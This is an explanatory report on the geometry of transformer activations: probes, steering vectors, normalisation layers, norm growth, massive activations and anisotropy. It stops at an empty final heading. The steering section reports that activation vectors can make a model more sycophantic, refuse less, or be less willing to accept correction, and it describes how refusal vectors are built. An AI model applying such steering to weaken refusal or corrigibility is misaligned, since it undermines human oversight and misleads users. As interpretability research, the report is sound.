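# Linear probes, steering vectors and the spherical geometry of transformer activations

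## What are linear probes, steering vectors and a spherical activation space?

Linear probes and steering vectors are two tools for working with a language model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether some property holds, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the internal state while the model is running, to make it flatter more, refuse less or talk more about weddings, for example. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use both tools because they need little computation and often work.

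Both tools also treat the space of internal states as flat. A probe takes a weighted sum, which amounts to drawing a flat boundary, and steering adds the same vector to every state. Some researchers have recently objected that the internal states behave more like points on a sphere. For example, Vu and Nguyen (2025) argued in *Angular Steering* that researchers should rotate a model's state instead of adding to it. Whether the flat tools fail depends a good deal on which of three separate claims "sphere" refers to.

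### The residual stream and its normalisation layers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The influential paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer then adds to this running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each block computes an output from the current vector and adds it to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of coordinates in small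 models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Some newer models instead use hyper-connections, a design in which each token has several parallel residual streams and each block receives a weighted mix of them. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used four streams in most of their experiments in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with a version of the design. The language models in the steering experiments below all have a single stream.

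A block does not receive the activation as it stands. A normalisation layer comes first and rescales it. Writing h for the activation, Vu and Nguyen give one layer as two updates:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

(The attention block also receives the normalised activations of earlier tokens.) Norm acts only on the copy that goes into the block. The stream itself is not normalised, and its length tends to grow with depth. Engineers call this pre-norm.

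In most openly released language models since 2023, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the normalisation layer is RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of an older method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. They suspected that the subtraction contributed little, and in their tests models without it performed about as well and ran 7% to 64% faster. For an activation x with d coordinates, the formula is

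RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

and g is a list of gains, one per coordinate, that the model learns in training and then applies to every token alike.

The toy activation (1, 5, 7) has squares 1, 25 and 49, whose mean is 25, so its root mean square is 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.2, 1, 1.4). The activation (10, 50, 70) is ten times as long and has a root mean square of 50, so dividing by 50 also gives (0.2, 1, 1.4). The result has length √3. With d coordinates it would have length √d, so this step puts every activation on a sphere of radius √d. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, but they don't restore the original lengths. With g = (2, 1, 0.5), both toy activations end up at (0.4, 1, 0.7). *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) states the general property that multiplying the input of RMSNorm by any positive number leaves the output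 unchanged.

### How researchers train a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave linear probes their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They recorded the outputs of one layer of an image classifier for many images. Then, without changing the network, they trained a separate linear classifier to predict each image's label from those outputs alone. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

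To fit a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, runs the language model on each, and stores the activation h at a chosen layer, often at the last token. An optimiser then looks for weights w and an offset b that make w·h + b positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones, where w·h is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in the fitting, because a probe with thousands of coordinates can memorise its training labels. The points where w·h + b equals zero form a flat sheet through activation space, and the probe's output depends only on which side of the sheet an activation falls. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a probe of this kind that separated true from false statements across a range of topics.

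A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover a property, but not that the network uses it. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last layer they probed, so flat boundaries separate images better in the deeper layers. But in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, probes on later layers also reduced the error, from 8% to 2%, so even random layers can make a property easier to extract.

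### How researchers make and add a steering vector

Steering changes a model's activations instead of only measuring them. In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs just two short prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a number, called the injection coefficient, added the result to the activations of an unrelated prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue as usual. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, but with the love vector added it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". On the 2019 model GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing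 wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than sentiment. Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, published that December, averages over many pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one showing the behaviour in question and one showing its opposite. With a₊ and a₋ for the activations at the two answer letters, the steering vector is

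v = average over all pairs of (a₊ − a₋)

This equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, so the method is generally called difference of means. It does not require pairs. For example, Vu and Nguyen took the mean activation over 416 harmful requests and subtracted the mean over 512 harmless ones to get a refusal vector.

Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the user's prompt, multiplying it by a positive number to increase the behaviour and by a negative number to reduce it. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. On test questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change by humans), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability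 of 0.57. Adding the corrigibility vector once raised that to 0.83, and subtracting it once lowered it to 0.45. Steering did not work this well for every behaviour. On the sycophancy questions, adding the vector should have raised the same model's probability of giving the sycophantic answer, but it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Larger multipliers also made the model's open-ended text worse. Vu and Nguyen connect this kind of problem to the lengths of activations, which grow from layer to layer, so a coefficient that suits one layer may be far too small or too large for another.

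The usual explanation for why linear probes and steering vectors work is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, a weighted sum of the activations can measure that concept, and adding a vector to them can change it.

### Norm, direction and distance on a globe

The norm of an activation, written ‖x‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For (1, 5, 7) the norm is √75, or about 8.66. Dividing an activation by its norm gives its direction, a vector of length 1, which here is about (0.12, 0.58, 0.81). In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) split every activation into its norm and direction. They also rescale the difference-of-means vector to length 1 to get a concept direction,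 and use the cosine between an activation and this direction as a concept score.

An ordinary globe makes these terms concrete. Picture an arrow from the centre of the Earth to some point. Its norm is the distance of that point from the centre, and its direction is the place on the surface that the arrow passes through. A satellite and the town directly beneath it have the same direction and different norms. The cosine depends only on the angle between two arrows:

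cos θ = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two arrows from the Earth's center is 1 if they pass through the same town, 0 if one passes through the North Pole and the other through any point on the Equator, and −1 if they pass through opposite points on the Earth's surface.

You can measure the distance between two places on Earth along the chord, which is a straight tunnel between them, or along the arc, which is the shortest route over the surface. On a sphere of radius 1, two points separated by an angle θ (in radians) have a chord of 2 sin(θ/2) and an arc of θ. From the North Pole to the Equator, the chord is about 9,000 kilometres and the arc about 10,000, and the middle of the tunnel is almost 1,900 kilometres underground. For two places one degree apart, both distances are about 111 kilometres and differ by less than two metres. Curvature matters less when the points are closer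 together, because a small patch of a sphere is nearly flat.

A geodesic is the shortest path that stays on the surface. On a globe it follows a great circle, a circle whose centre is the globe's centre. Madrid and New York have almost the same latitude, yet the shortest flight between them bends north, because a line of latitude (other than the Equator) is not a great circle. The same formulas define angles, chords and arcs in higher dimensions. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 coordinates, so their directions are points on a sphere in 1,600-dimensional space.

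### Three meanings of "spherical"

People who call activation space spherical may be describing the activations a layer produces, how the model processes them, or the shape of one concept. Each kind of spherical geometry would cause a different problem for probes and steering.

In the spherical picture, a layer's activations have nearly constant norms, so they all lie close to the surface of one large sphere. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) models activations as points on a sphere because their norms concentrate tightly within a layer. It measures the distance between them along the arc and restores the original norm after steering. Constant norms would call methods based on straight-line geometry into question. Difference of means uses the average of each class of activations, which would lie inside the sphere, where the layer produces no activations.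 A linear probe's flat boundary would meet the sphere in a circle, so the "yes" region would be a cap. Adding a steering vector would generally change the norm and could move the activation into a region that the later layers were not trained on.

A spherical activation space can also mean that the model ignores the length of its activations, whatever those lengths are. This claim about the model's computation rests on RMSNorm, which gives each block the same input for (1, 5, 7) as for (10, 50, 70). But length matters when the block adds its output back to the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the same output has little effect on a long activation but can turn a short one substantially. If a block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to an activation, the activation turns by about 27 degrees if its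 norm is 2 and by about 3 degrees if its norm is 20.

Because raw activations include their lengths, a probe might succeed by picking up a difference in norm that no block receives. A steering coefficient may also have no consistent effect, because the same added vector changes the direction of some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all.

Constant activation norms don't imply that a model ignores the norm, or vice versa. For example, a layer's activations could vary widely in norm while every block receives only their direction. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore run separate experiments on how much norms vary, which differs between model families, and on whether concepts are encoded in the direction or the norm.

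The remaining claim is that the values of a single concept may lie along a curve. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several reported cases. In GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle, and so do the months of the year. In three other models, the numbers used in two-digit addition follow a spiral. Researchers call such a shape a concept manifold. It does not depend on norms or RMSNorm, since a circle can lie in a flat plane and a network without normalisation layers could contain one.

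A curved concept would cause problems for linear probes and steering vectors even if activations could have any length. A single weighted sum flattens the circle of days onto a line, like a hoop seen edge-on, so days on the near and far sides overlap. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in different directions, so no single steering vector can move every day to the next. A straight path from Monday to Thursday also cuts across the inside of the circle, where the activations may not represent any day.

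## Do the activations of one layer lie on a sphere?

The activations of one layer lie roughly on a sphere for most tokens in most of the models that researchers have measured. At a given layer of a Llama or Qwen model, the norm of an activation typically differs from the average by 5% to 15%. But the first token of a prompt can have a norm many times larger than the others, and norms vary far more in one Gemma model than in the rest. The radius of the sphere also changes from layer to layer.

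### How norms grow from layer to layer

In 2023, two interpretability researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL and found that the norm of a typical activation grew by about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, the norm would grow about eightfold over all 48 layers. Most of the other models they tried also showed long stretches of exponential growth, although the norm fell in some of EleutherAI's models.

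Their favoured explanation was that LayerNorm makes it hard for a block to erase what an earlier block wrote. To erase a vector v, a block has to write exactly −v. But its input is a rescaled copy of the activation, which preserves the size of v relative to the rest of the stream and loses its actual length. It's easier to write something slightly longer than before, so that old information becomes a smaller share of the total. At 4.5% growth per layer, that share halves about every 16 layers. Much of the growth seems to be built into the weights. When the researchers fed the MLPs random inputs of a fixed size, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 still grew at the same rate as the real ones.

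*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) supports this with a simple argument. Suppose each block writes a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the sum of 100 of them has a length of about 10. Another vector of length 1 would turn that activation by less than 6 degrees. To have as much influence as all the earlier blocks combined, the next block would need to write a vector of length 10. The paper suggests that the extra length comes mostly from the gains in the normalisation layers, because training penalises large weights elsewhere.

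An output can also have a part that points along the activation, and that part lengthens the activation without turning it. Figliolia and Millidge list such outputs as one cause of norm growth, and their proposed network removes the part of each output parallel to the stream. The network also keeps the direction of the stream on a sphere of fixed radius and carries the norm separately, so the spherical picture is true of it by design.

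Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) put bounds on the growth in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They assumed that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, which isn't true of real ones. Under that assumption, the variance of an activation's coordinates grows at least in proportion to the number of layers and at most exponentially. The norm is proportional to the square root of this variance, so the lower bound matches the Pythagoras argument and the upper bound allows the steady percentage growth of GPT-2 XL. The variance also grew with depth in a 130-million-parameter Llama-style model they trained.

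If the vectors that later blocks add are small relative to the activation, they hardly change its direction. Sun, Song and colleagues measured the angle between a token's activations at different depths, averaged over 256,000 tokens of web text. In nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B, the activation was within 36 degrees of its direction at preceding layers. In the last third of Llama-2-13B, the angle was close to zero. They could also delete many of the deeper layers, one at a time, with little effect on scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. To slow the growth of the activation's norm, they divide the normalised input of layer l by √l.

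How much the norms grow depends heavily on the model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that over the layers it analysed, norms grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. In controlled experiments, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that deeper models of the same width had higher variance at the last layer. In the experiments of *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512.

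Activation norms can grow from layer to layer and still be constant within each layer. If every activation in GPT-2 XL had a norm of exactly 100 at layer 10, then with 4.5% growth per layer, every activation would have a norm of about 375 at layer 40. Each layer's activations would lie on a sphere, and the radius would increase with each layer. A researcher who pooled the two layers would find two different norms and might conclude that there was no sphere, so each layer has to be tested separately.

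### How much norms vary within a layer

The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. It is zero on a perfect sphere. If it is 5% and the norms follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within 5% of the mean.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports the strongest evidence for the sphere. It records the last-token activation for 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and divides each activation's norm by the mean for its layer. The coefficient of variation of these scaled norms was between 2.5% and 7.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Norms varied more in the first three layers of Falcon-7B, where the coefficient reached 16.5%, but from the fourth layer on it did not exceed 8.5% in any layer of the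 four models. In four further models it stayed below 15%, and was highest in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

Some of this concentration would happen in almost any high-dimensional space. If the d coordinates of an activation were drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the norm would have a coefficient of variation of about 1/√(2d), which is 1.1% for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B. Real norms vary several times as much, so activations lie in a thicker shell than independent coordinates would produce. A coefficient of variation of 5% is therefore not evidence that training or the architecture pushes activations towards a common length.

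TruthfulQA is also a narrow sample of text, since it consists of short questions and short answers. Aparin and Gaintseva used ten corpora, including web pages, news articles, stories, scientific papers and computer code. They measured seven models at the layer three quarters of the way through, and compared the last prompt token with all prompt tokens and with generated tokens. The table gives the coefficients of variation.

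| Model | Last prompt token: lowest to highest corpus | Last prompt token: average | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4–9% | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 5–10% | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5–9% | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5–15% | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5–13% | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
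| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 5–13% | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 17–88% | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% |

For the last prompt token, the Llama and Qwen figures are close to those from TruthfulQA alone. Norms varied most on news articles and web text, and in five of these six models they varied least on biomedical questions, possibly because questions tend to end in the same way, while a passage of web text can break off at any word.

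The two teams drew opposite conclusions from fairly similar numbers. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* treats its measurements as support for its spherical model. In a blog post about their paper, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) reported typical variation of 10% to 15% in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen and concluded that "the sphericality hypothesis was not supported".

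How closely activations must fit a sphere depends on what the approximation is used for. If two activations have the same norm and are 60 degrees apart, their midpoint is 13% shorter than either, which would be unusual in a layer where norms vary by 8%. If they are 30 degrees apart, the midpoint is only 3% shorter, which would be ordinary. At this level of variation, curvature could cause trouble for averages and straight paths between distant activations, but there is little reason, judging by norm, to expect trouble between nearby ones. Methods that restore each token's own norm after steering don't need a common radius, as Aparin and Gaintseva point out.

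Gemma-2-9B doesn't fit the spherical picture. Its coefficient of variation was 17% on biomedical questions, 21% on news articles, 82% on online comments and 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the architecture, because Gemma 2 models normalise the output of each block as well as its input. That can't be the full explanation, because the smaller Gemma-2-2B has the same extra normalisation layers, yet *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* found a coefficient of only 5% to 13% in its later layers. The texts don't explain the gap either, since Gemma-2-9B reached 51% on TruthfulQA questions. The two experiments differed in model size and in whether the text included an answer, and neither isolated the cause.

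A single token can produce the figures for all prompt tokens, which seem to show that activations don't lie on a sphere in any of the models. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, 99 with a norm of 1 and one with a norm of 100. The coefficient of variation of the norms is 495%, but it would be zero without the outlier. In Llama and Qwen models, the outlier is usually the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the relative norm at the first position peaks at about 310 in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and at 11 in layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B.

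In these models each token receives information only from earlier tokens, and the first token has none before it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the activations of a fixed first token therefore don't depend on the text that follows. Many models start every prompt with the same marker, so its activation is a single fixed point far outside the shell. Researchers can leave it out when they measure norms or compute averages. They may need to leave out other tokens too, because the activations of commas, full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of" sometimes also lie far outside the shell.

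The last column of the table matters most for steering, since many methods act on every token the model generates. Norms varied by 11% to 16% in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models and by 21% in Gemma-2-9B, less than half its figure for the last prompt token. They varied by 90% in the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, whose norms were much less stable when it generated text freely, particularly in the later layers.

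### Why normalised activations lie on an ellipsoid

All of these measurements concern activations in the residual stream. Inside RMSNorm there is an exact sphere, whatever the original norms, but only until the gains stretch it. If y is the output for an activation with d coordinates, then

(y₁/g₁)² + … + (y_d/g_d)² = d

when none of the gains is zero. This is the equation of an ellipsoid centred on the origin, whose half-width along coordinate i is |gᵢ|√d. With the gains (2, 1, 0.5) from the toy example in the previous section, the half-widths are about 3.5, 1.7 and 0.9. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid that depends only on the gains. It remains a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows.

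The stretching changes angles as well as lengths. The vectors (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are at right angles. Multiplying them by the same gains gives (2, 1, 0.5) and (2, 0, −0.5), which are about 37 degrees apart. So the cosine between two activations in the residual stream can differ a lot from the cosine between the vectors that the next block receives. The attention block and the MLP have separate normalisation layers with separate gains, so even one layer has two ellipsoids.

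The ellipsoid can be treated as a sphere in two ways. *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic* (Zhang, Lin and Chen, 2026) proposes measuring lengths and angles with a weighted dot product, under which the ellipsoid is a sphere. For the output, the weights that achieve this are 1/gᵢ², as the equation above shows, although the paper's formula has gᵢ². *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the gains out of the formula for RMSNorm, because a matrix multiplication always follows and its weights can absorb them. On this view, the block receives a point on a true sphere, and its weights scale some coordinates more than others. The model's computation is the same under either description, but anyone who measures angles has to choose between the vectors before and after the gains are applied.

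GPT-2 and some other older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that this removes the part of the activation that points along (1, 1, …, 1). For example, the activation (1, 5, 7) has mean 13/3, and subtracting it leaves about (−3.3, 0.7, 2.7). Dividing by the standard deviation then gives about (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07), which has length √3. LayerNorm gives the same result for (11, 15, 17), which is (1, 5, 7) with 10 added to every coordinate, whereas RMSNorm gives different results for the two.

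After LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the coordinates add up to zero, so the activations lie in a flat slice through the origin, which meets the sphere in a sphere of one dimension fewer. In the three-dimensional toy example, the outputs of RMSNorm's division step can lie anywhere on the surface of a ball, but those of LayerNorm's can lie only on a circle. The gains stretch this smaller sphere into an ellipsoid as well. LayerNorm then adds a learned bias to each coordinate, which, according to *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024), shifts the ellipsoid away from the origin. Both kinds of layer also add a tiny constant before taking the square root, to avoid division by zero, so very short activations end up slightly inside the surface.

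### Whether models use the length of an activation

Normalisation removes an activation's length from each block's input, but a model could still use length because the same update turns a longer activation less. Length seems to carry almost no information about the concepts that steering researchers usually study. Aparin and Gaintseva found that classifiers given only the norm barely beat chance at detecting truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity, even in Gemma. Length might still have other uses, and four lines of research are relevant to that possibility.

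The clearest case for transformers concerns confidence. After the last layer, the model normalises the activation again and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities, and larger gaps between scores mean more confident predictions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, a few units in the last MLP that add long vectors to the residual stream but have almost no direct effect on the scores. In GPT-2 small, the activation has 768 coordinates, and the unembedding maps about a dozen directions to nearly zero. The vectors that entropy neurons add lie almost entirely in those directions.

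Entropy neurons act through the normalisation layer. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 3, which gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 95%. An entropy neuron then adds a vector in an ignored direction, as long as the activation and at right angles to it. This makes the activation √2 times as long, so the final normalisation shrinks every component by an extra factor of √2. The gap between the scores falls from 3 to about 2.1, and the probability falls to 89%. The neuron has lowered the model's confidence without changing which token is more likely.

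To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons of GPT-2 small to their average values and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement while holding the divisor in the final LayerNorm fixed. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it substantially reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction. They also found entropy neurons in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama 2 families, with up to 7 billion parameters, so the mechanism occurs with both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. The neurons appear to serve as a way to hedge the model's predictions. For example, when text repeats itself, they make the model less confident that the repetition will continue.

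Entropy neurons, which people sometimes cite as proof that models use the norm, show this only in a limited sense. Doubling the whole activation before the final normalisation would not change the probabilities. An entropy neuron changes them because it lengthens only one part of the activation, turning the whole activation towards directions that the unembedding ignores. A researcher who recorded only the activations' directions would still see everything the unembedding uses. A steering method that keeps the norm fixed can also affect the model's confidence if it moves the activation towards or away from those ignored directions.

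Another way to find out what normalisation does is to remove it, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did with all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Instead of dividing each activation by its own standard deviation, they divided it by a fixed number, the average standard deviation at that point in the network. Changing every normalisation layer at once destroyed the model's performance, so they changed one at a time and briefly retrained the model after each change. The resulting models were only slightly worse at predicting text. On a filtered set of documents, the loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.37 to 2.40.

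This result fits well with nearly constant norms. If all the activations at a layer had the same standard deviation, dividing them by the average standard deviation would be the same as dividing each by its own. But the retraining made the norms more alike, so this isn't a measurement of the original GPT-2. In the original GPT-2 medium, the norm of the first token jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the version without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues had added a training penalty that encouraged similar norms, but they saw the same change in runs without it.

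The modified models could respond to length, but they lost the ability to use normalisation to control confidence. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect, and the model became overconfident. On an unfiltered set of documents, the modified GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 instead of about 2.4, because it was extremely confident and wrong on a very small number of sequences. So GPT-2 can handle most text without dividing by length, but the division seems to protect it from rare, extreme errors. Baroni and colleagues tested only GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, so the result may not carry over to current models with RMSNorm.

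The third case is the odd first token. Its activation vector is very long because of massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates. Tokens with massive activations tend to be attention sinks, meaning that many later tokens attend strongly to them regardless of what the sink tokens mean. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the values appear at the MLP of layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single coordinate in the input of the responsible MLP triggers the massive activations when its value is extreme enough.

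The late blocks erase the extreme values that an earlier block wrote, although researchers in 2023 thought this kind of erasure would be hard. These values hardly change from one text to another, so the model can learn fixed opposite values that cancel them. This wouldn't work for ordinary tokens, whose values vary more with the text.

Suppose one of an activation's 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and the others are about 1. The root mean square is about 16, so RMSNorm turns the large coordinate into 64 and the others into about 0.06. The next block receives almost the same vector regardless of the other coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare such vectors to extra parameters of the model, which attention can use to form sinks. The blocks respond only to the activation's direction, but its length matters because it keeps the vector they receive nearly constant. In the affected coordinates,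 the middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive ones already there, which are far too small to turn the activation.

Models don't seem to need this arrangement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation, which suppressed the massive activations but left the attention sinks, and the models predicted text as well as before. Baroni and colleagues similarly found that the first token in GPT-2 medium lost its great length, but the share of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) for which it was a sink fell only from 55% to 45%.

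Massive activations may have more to do with training than with what the finished model computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) builds on an account based on gradients, which are used to adjust the weights during training. A token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them. A normalisation layer scales the gradients passing back through it in proportion to 1/RMS(x), where x is the activation vector, so a very long vector reduces the gradients that reach the token. In a test using a modified architecture that weakens some of the gradients in another way, massive activations shrank and attention sinks persisted, as the account predicts.

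We have to look beyond transformers to find a network that actually stores information in magnitudes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running state. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them, which required storing the whole sequence in one vector. Networks of every size, from 48 to 1,024 coordinates, learned to do it.

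The large networks stored each position in its own set of directions. When the researchers swapped the contents of these directions between two sequences, networks with 1,024 coordinates produced the expected new sequence every time, but networks with 48 or 64 essentially never did. The small networks used the same directions for every position but a different scale for each, so the symbols were nested like the layers of an onion. To replace a symbol, the researchers subtracted its vector at the scale for that position and added another symbol's vector at the same scale. This worked 83% of the time with 48 coordinates and 87% with 64.

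These GRUs had no normalisation layer between the state and the output, so doubling the state could change the output. In a transformer, RMSNorm would cancel the doubling but preserve the onion's layers, because dividing an activation by one number doesn't change the ratios between its parts. If one symbol's vector is ten times as long as another's, it is still ten times as long afterwards. A transformer could therefore in principle store a sequence this way with every activation exactly on a sphere. However, Csordás and colleagues found onions only in small GRUs on one artificial task. Their larger GRUs had room for separate directions and used those instead.

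## How are activations spread over the sphere?

Activations crowd together on the sphere. If they were spread evenly, two unrelated activations would be nearly at right angles. With 4,096 coordinates, their cosine would average zero and lie between −0.03 and 0.03 about 95% of the time. In language models, the activations of unrelated words often have cosines above 0.5. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy. It makes cosines harder to interpret, but it also keeps activations close enough that the sphere's curvature has little effect on the distances between them.

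### A shared mean and a few extreme coordinates

Kawin Ethayarajh documented anisotropy in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, in 2019. Two papers from 2021 traced it to different sources. According to *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), Daniel Biś and colleagues argued that all the activations share a common shift and are spread much more evenly once the mean is subtracted. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed that a few coordinates can dominate cosine similarity while contributing little to the model's behaviour.

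To see the effect of a shared mean, suppose every activation in a layer is the sum of the same mean vector, of length 8, and an individual part of length 6 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, every activation has norm √(64 + 36) = 10, so the activations lie exactly on a sphere. If the individual parts of two unrelated activations are at right angles to each other, the dot product of the two activations comes only from the shared mean and is 8 × 8 = 64. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 64 / (10 × 10) = 0.64, and the angle is about 50 degrees.

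If the mean pointed to the North Pole of a globe, these activations would all lie on the parallel at 53 degrees north, and none would lie at the Pole. A parallel on a real globe is a circle, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it is a high-dimensional sphere, with room for thousands of individual parts at right angles to one another.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures anisotropy by the average cosine between random pairs of activations and by the length of the mean activation divided by the average norm. In the example, the second measure is 8/10 = 0.8, and its square, 0.64, is the average cosine.

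A single large coordinate can raise the cosine between activations just as a long mean vector does. Suppose each activation has 4,096 coordinates, one of which is always 100 while the others are randomly 1 or −1. The dot product of two activations is then about 10,000 and each squared norm is about 14,100, so the cosine is about 0.71. Without the large coordinate, it would be close to zero.

Real models have such coordinates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) counts the coordinates that are more than 15 times as large as the median in at least one layer. There are 14 among the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B and 53 among the 5,120 of Qwen-3-14B. These coordinates have nearly the same values for every token, so they form part of the shared mean.

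Findings differ on how many tokens have the most extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in only a few tokens, such as the first, in Llama and Qwen models. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them in every token of the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models it examined, with larger values in larger models. The two papers may use different thresholds for "extreme".

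### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

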